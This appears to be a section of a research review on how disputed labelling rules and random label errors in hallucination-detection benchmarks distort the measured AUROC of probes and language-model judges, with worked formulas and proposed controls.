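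In *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025), language-model judges searched fact-checking benchmarks for labels that looked wrong or ambiguous. Five researchers then examined the flagged examples and agreed on 52.4% of them. This figure gives a rough idea of agreement on suspicious examples only, but those are the examples where a probe's score is most likely to depend on the labelling rules.

### Four recurring disputes

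The Harwick passage can illustrate the disagreements that come up again and again:

- **Reasonable inference.** "The library closed in 2017." The passage mentions a reopening in March 2019 after two years of repairs, but the library could have closed before the repairs began.
- **True facts absent from the source.** "The library has a café." It does, but the passage doesn't mention it.
- **Vague paraphrase.** "The library runs regular activities for children." The passage mentions one activity, a weekly story hour.
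- **Omission that misleads.** Suppose the passage also said that only members may attend the story hour. A summary that mentions "a story hour every Saturday at ten" and leaves out the restriction could send the visiting family on a wasted trip.

The written rules of the four datasets would probably lead to these labels:

| Dispute | Maynez and colleagues | RAGTruth | FaithBench | VeriGray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
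| Inference | Supported | Unsupported | Benign | Supported, if the passage implies it |
| True addition | Unsupported, but factual | Unsupported, tagged as possibly true | Benign | Out-Dependent |
| Vague paraphrase | Supported | Supported, unless the meaning changes | Questionable | Supported, because the claim is weaker |
| Omission | Supported | Supported | Supported | Supported |

RAGTruth's rules on inference are not entirely consistent. Its guidelines treat inferred details as a subtle kind of baseless information, but the prompt that Niu and colleagues gave to language-model judges exempts anything that can be inferred from the source.

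All four datasets label only what a response contains, so annotators cannot mark a missing sentence as an error. They can mark an omission that changes a claim. FaithBench, for example, treats "The Earth was flat" as unwanted when the source reads "The Earth was believed flat". But the story-hour claim is correct, only incomplete, so a probe trained on any of these labels would learn to treat the misleading summary as good.

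### Agreement on longer summaries

Under the usual rule, one unsupported sentence makes a whole summary unsupported. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, tested whether people follow this rule when they give a summary a single label. Five language models scored each sentence separately. The researchers then took the minimum of each summary's sentence scores, which follows the rule, and the mean, which gives partial credit, and checked which correlated better with the existing label.

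On two of four datasets, the mean did better for all five judges. One of these, HaluEval, provides little evidence about annotators because GPT-3.5 generated its unsupported summaries on request. The other combines several collections of non-CNN/DailyMail summaries and is better evidence. In that dataset, all five judges flagged at least one sentence in 40% of the summaries that people had labelled faithful. A reviewer checked 28 flagged sentences and confirmed that 22 were unsupported.

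The longest summaries, in DiverSumm, average 8.5 sentences. Judges agreed modestly with people on these, with correlations of 0.15 to 0.46 for the minimum and 0.28 to 0.41 for the mean. The mean did better for three of the five judges. All five judges flagged a sentence in only 7% of the summaries that people had accepted, and the reviewer checked ten of the flagged sentences and confirmed five. These results don't show that annotators tire and overlook more in longer texts.

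*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) labels each sentence and gives the whole text the strictest of those labels. This enforces the strict rule, but it makes longer texts more likely to be wrongly flagged. In a manual check by Zhang and colleagues, even the best judge differed from a human reader on 10% to 14% of sentences. If a judge wrongly flags 10% of supported sentences, independently of one another, it will mislabel a fully supported one-sentence answer 10% of the time and a fully supported eight-sentence summary 57% of the time (1 − 0.9⁸). A judge that is accurate enough for short answers can therefore be too unreliable for long summaries.

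### Entailment models and language-model judges

Automatic labels cost much less than human ones, but they are often based on a different rule. An entailment model's scores were the best automatic measure Maynez and colleagues tried, but still a rough one. The scores had a correlation of 0.431 with human judgements of support, compared with less than 0.2 for word overlap.

*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) examines the errors entailment models make when they are used to label answers. Three small models answered 300 questions each, and a human annotator labelled an answer wrong if it contradicted the reference answer or included a false detail. A second annotator independently labelled a third of the answers, and agreement between the two was high (kappa = 0.81). An entailment model then checked whether the reference answer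 implied each model's answer. It flagged 468 of the roughly 499 answers the annotator had accepted, and missed only six that the annotator had labelled wrong. The reference answers were very short, so almost any additional detail counted as unsupported, even if it was true.

Language-model judges can also mark a detail as wrong just because the reference doesn't mention it, depending on their prompt. When the prompt required support from the reference, GPT-5.4 flagged 144 of the 147 answers by Mistral 7B that the annotator had accepted. Under a second prompt, a detail missing from the reference counted as an error only if it was false or contradicted the reference. Kappa between GPT-5.4 and the annotator was 0.02 to 0.31 with the first prompt, depending on which model had written the answers, and 0.62 to 0.78 with the second. Claude Opus 4.7 already scored 0.69 to 0.74 with the first prompt,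 so two strong judges can apply the same instruction very differently.

These were short answers scored against a reference. On RAGTruth, where the judge has the full source, GPT-4-turbo also flagged far more responses than the annotators did. It caught every unsupported data-to-text response, but its precision was 64.3%, exactly the share of data-to-text responses in the test set that were unsupported, so it must have flagged every response. Its results on summaries imply that it flagged about 70%, compared with 23% for the annotators. GPT-5 did better on VeriGray's sentences, with a balanced accuracy of 82.5%, but Ding and colleagues had first removed the doubtful classes. With those classes included, language-model judges mostly labelled Out-Dependent sentences as supported, perhaps because they implicitly filled in the missing knowledge.

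Two detectors that read a model's internal states, LLM-Check and ReDeEP, scored only 54% to 57% on the same VeriGray sentences. Ding and colleagues ran both on Llama 2 7B with a fixed cut-off, so a poorly placed cut-off may partly explain the low scores.

Human annotators miss things too. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash to check two older sets of labelled news summaries, QAGS-C and SummEval. Two of the researchers then reviewed the cases in which the two models and the original label didn't all agree. Where both models contradicted the label, the reviewers agreed with the models in 15 of 21 cases on QAGS-C and 55 of 63 on SummEval. The reviewers' independent verdicts matched on 88% of the disputed summaries in QAGS-C and 83% in SummEval. But both reviewers had seen the models' explanations and the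 phrases the models flagged before deciding, which could have swayed them in the same direction. A fairer test would hide the source of each judgement and give equally detailed reasons for the original label.

### The effect of random label errors

Suppose the true classes are equally common and a share *e* of the labels in each class is wrong, at random and regardless of the probe's score. Take a pair with one response labelled unsupported and one labelled supported. Both labels are correct with probability (1 − *e*)², and the probe then ranks the pair correctly with probability *A*, its true AUROC. Both are wrong with probability *e*², and the ranking counts as correct with probability 1 − *A*. In the remaining cases the two responses really belong to the same class, so the result is a coin toss. Adding these up gives

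$$A_{\text{measured}} = (1-e)^2 A + e^2(1-A) + e(1-e) = e + (1-2e)A$$

If a probe's true AUROC is 0.90 and 15% of the labels are wrong, its measured AUROC is 0.15 + 0.7 × 0.90 = 0.78. A perfect probe would score 0.85.

If summaries have more label errors than questions, a signal can seem to transfer poorly even when it works equally well on both. For example, if 5% of labels are wrong for questions and 15% for summaries, a probe with a true AUROC of 0.90 on both tasks scores 0.86 on questions and 0.78 on summaries.

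How much wrong labels lower the measured AUROC also depends on how common unsupported responses are. With 15% of labels wrong and a true AUROC of 0.90, the measured AUROC is about 0.77 when 64% of responses are unsupported, as in RAGTruth's data-to-text test set. It is about 0.73 when 23% are unsupported, as in RAGTruth's summaries.

If annotators make mistakes independently, their agreement rate can be used to estimate the error rate *e*. RAGTruth reports agreement on 91.8% of responses, which is about what two annotators would reach if each erred 4.3% of the time. At that error rate, a detector with a true score of 0.90 on balanced classes would score 0.87. Random labelling error alone is therefore unlikely to explain why some detectors' scores dropped much more than this between tasks.

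Random errors in the training labels do less harm. If the classes are balanced and a fraction *e* of the labels in each is flipped at random, the difference in means shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2*e* but keeps the same direction on average, so enough examples can make up for the errors.

### When a probe learns the labelling rule

Systematic disagreement is harder to detect because it can leave the measured score high. Suppose the first number in a hidden state is 2 if a response contains a false claim and 0 otherwise, and the second is 2 if the response adds a true fact missing from the source and 0 otherwise. Suppose also that the four combinations, (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 2), are equally common.

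Strict annotators label a response as bad if it contains a false claim or an added fact. The bad responses then average (4/3, 4/3) and the good ones (0, 0), so the difference in means weights both numbers equally. This direction separates the strict labels perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. Labels from lenient annotators, who accept true additions, would have given the direction (2, 0), which also separates those labels perfectly.

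Applying the strict direction to a task with lenient labels lowers AUROC to 0.875, because a response with only a false claim gets the same score as one with only a true addition. The drop comes from the mismatch in labeling rules. The hidden states contain everything needed for a perfect score under either rule, and none of the annotators has made a mistake. A researcher who missed the mismatch could conclude that part of the signal doesn't carry over. High agreement wouldn't reveal the problem, since annotators who follow the same rule agree with one another.

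Datasets containing the same kind of text can set different thresholds for labelling it consistent. SummEval and QAGS-C both consist of news summaries. In the versions Atasoy and colleagues used, a SummEval summary counts as consistent only if all three experts gave it full marks, while a QAGS-C sentence needs only two of three votes. Labels can also come from different sources. *LUMINA* (2025) evaluates one detector on both RAGTruth, which people labelled, and HalluRAG, which GPT-4o labelled and people checked.

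Labels for extractive questions can also be wrong. Lavi and colleagues examined 100 errors and found that 26 were due to wrong labels. But a disputed short answer is usually easier to settle, because annotators can check it against the passage. With summaries, annotators often disagree about what should count as support, which they can't resolve by rereading the passage.

### Telling a lost signal from a changed label

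When a probe does worse on a new task, the signal may have weakened, the cut-off may be in the wrong place, or the labels may have become noisier or changed their meaning. Different controls separate these causes:

| Possible cause | Control | Result if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Misplaced cut-off | Report AUROC, and reset the cut-off on labelled examples from the new task | AUROC holds up, and F1 recovers |
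| More random label errors | Have two people independently label part of each task, and correct AUROC for the estimated error rate | The corrected AUROCs are similar |
| Changed label definition | Have the same annotators relabel samples from both tasks under one written rule | The gap narrows with the new labels |
| Weaker or different signal | Train a second probe on the new task, using the common labels | The first probe's loss remains |

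In the last case, the second probe's score shows whether a linear probe can still recover the information along a different direction. The relabelling has to cover both training and test data, because ProbeDrift's transfer scores depended on the correctness function used to label each.

Relabelling should also keep doubtful cases separate. A researcher could then report AUROC three times, with these cases counted as supported, counted as unsupported and left out. A probe that does well on a new task under only one of these rules may have learned the labelling rule rather than whether the source supports the text.

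RAGTruth already allows a version of this test that needs no new annotation. Rathmayr and colleagues could reclassify the responses whose only unsupported spans are possibly true or come from an empty field, then rescore their existing probes. If the gap between questions and summaries changed noticeably, part of it would be due to what annotators counted as unsupported.
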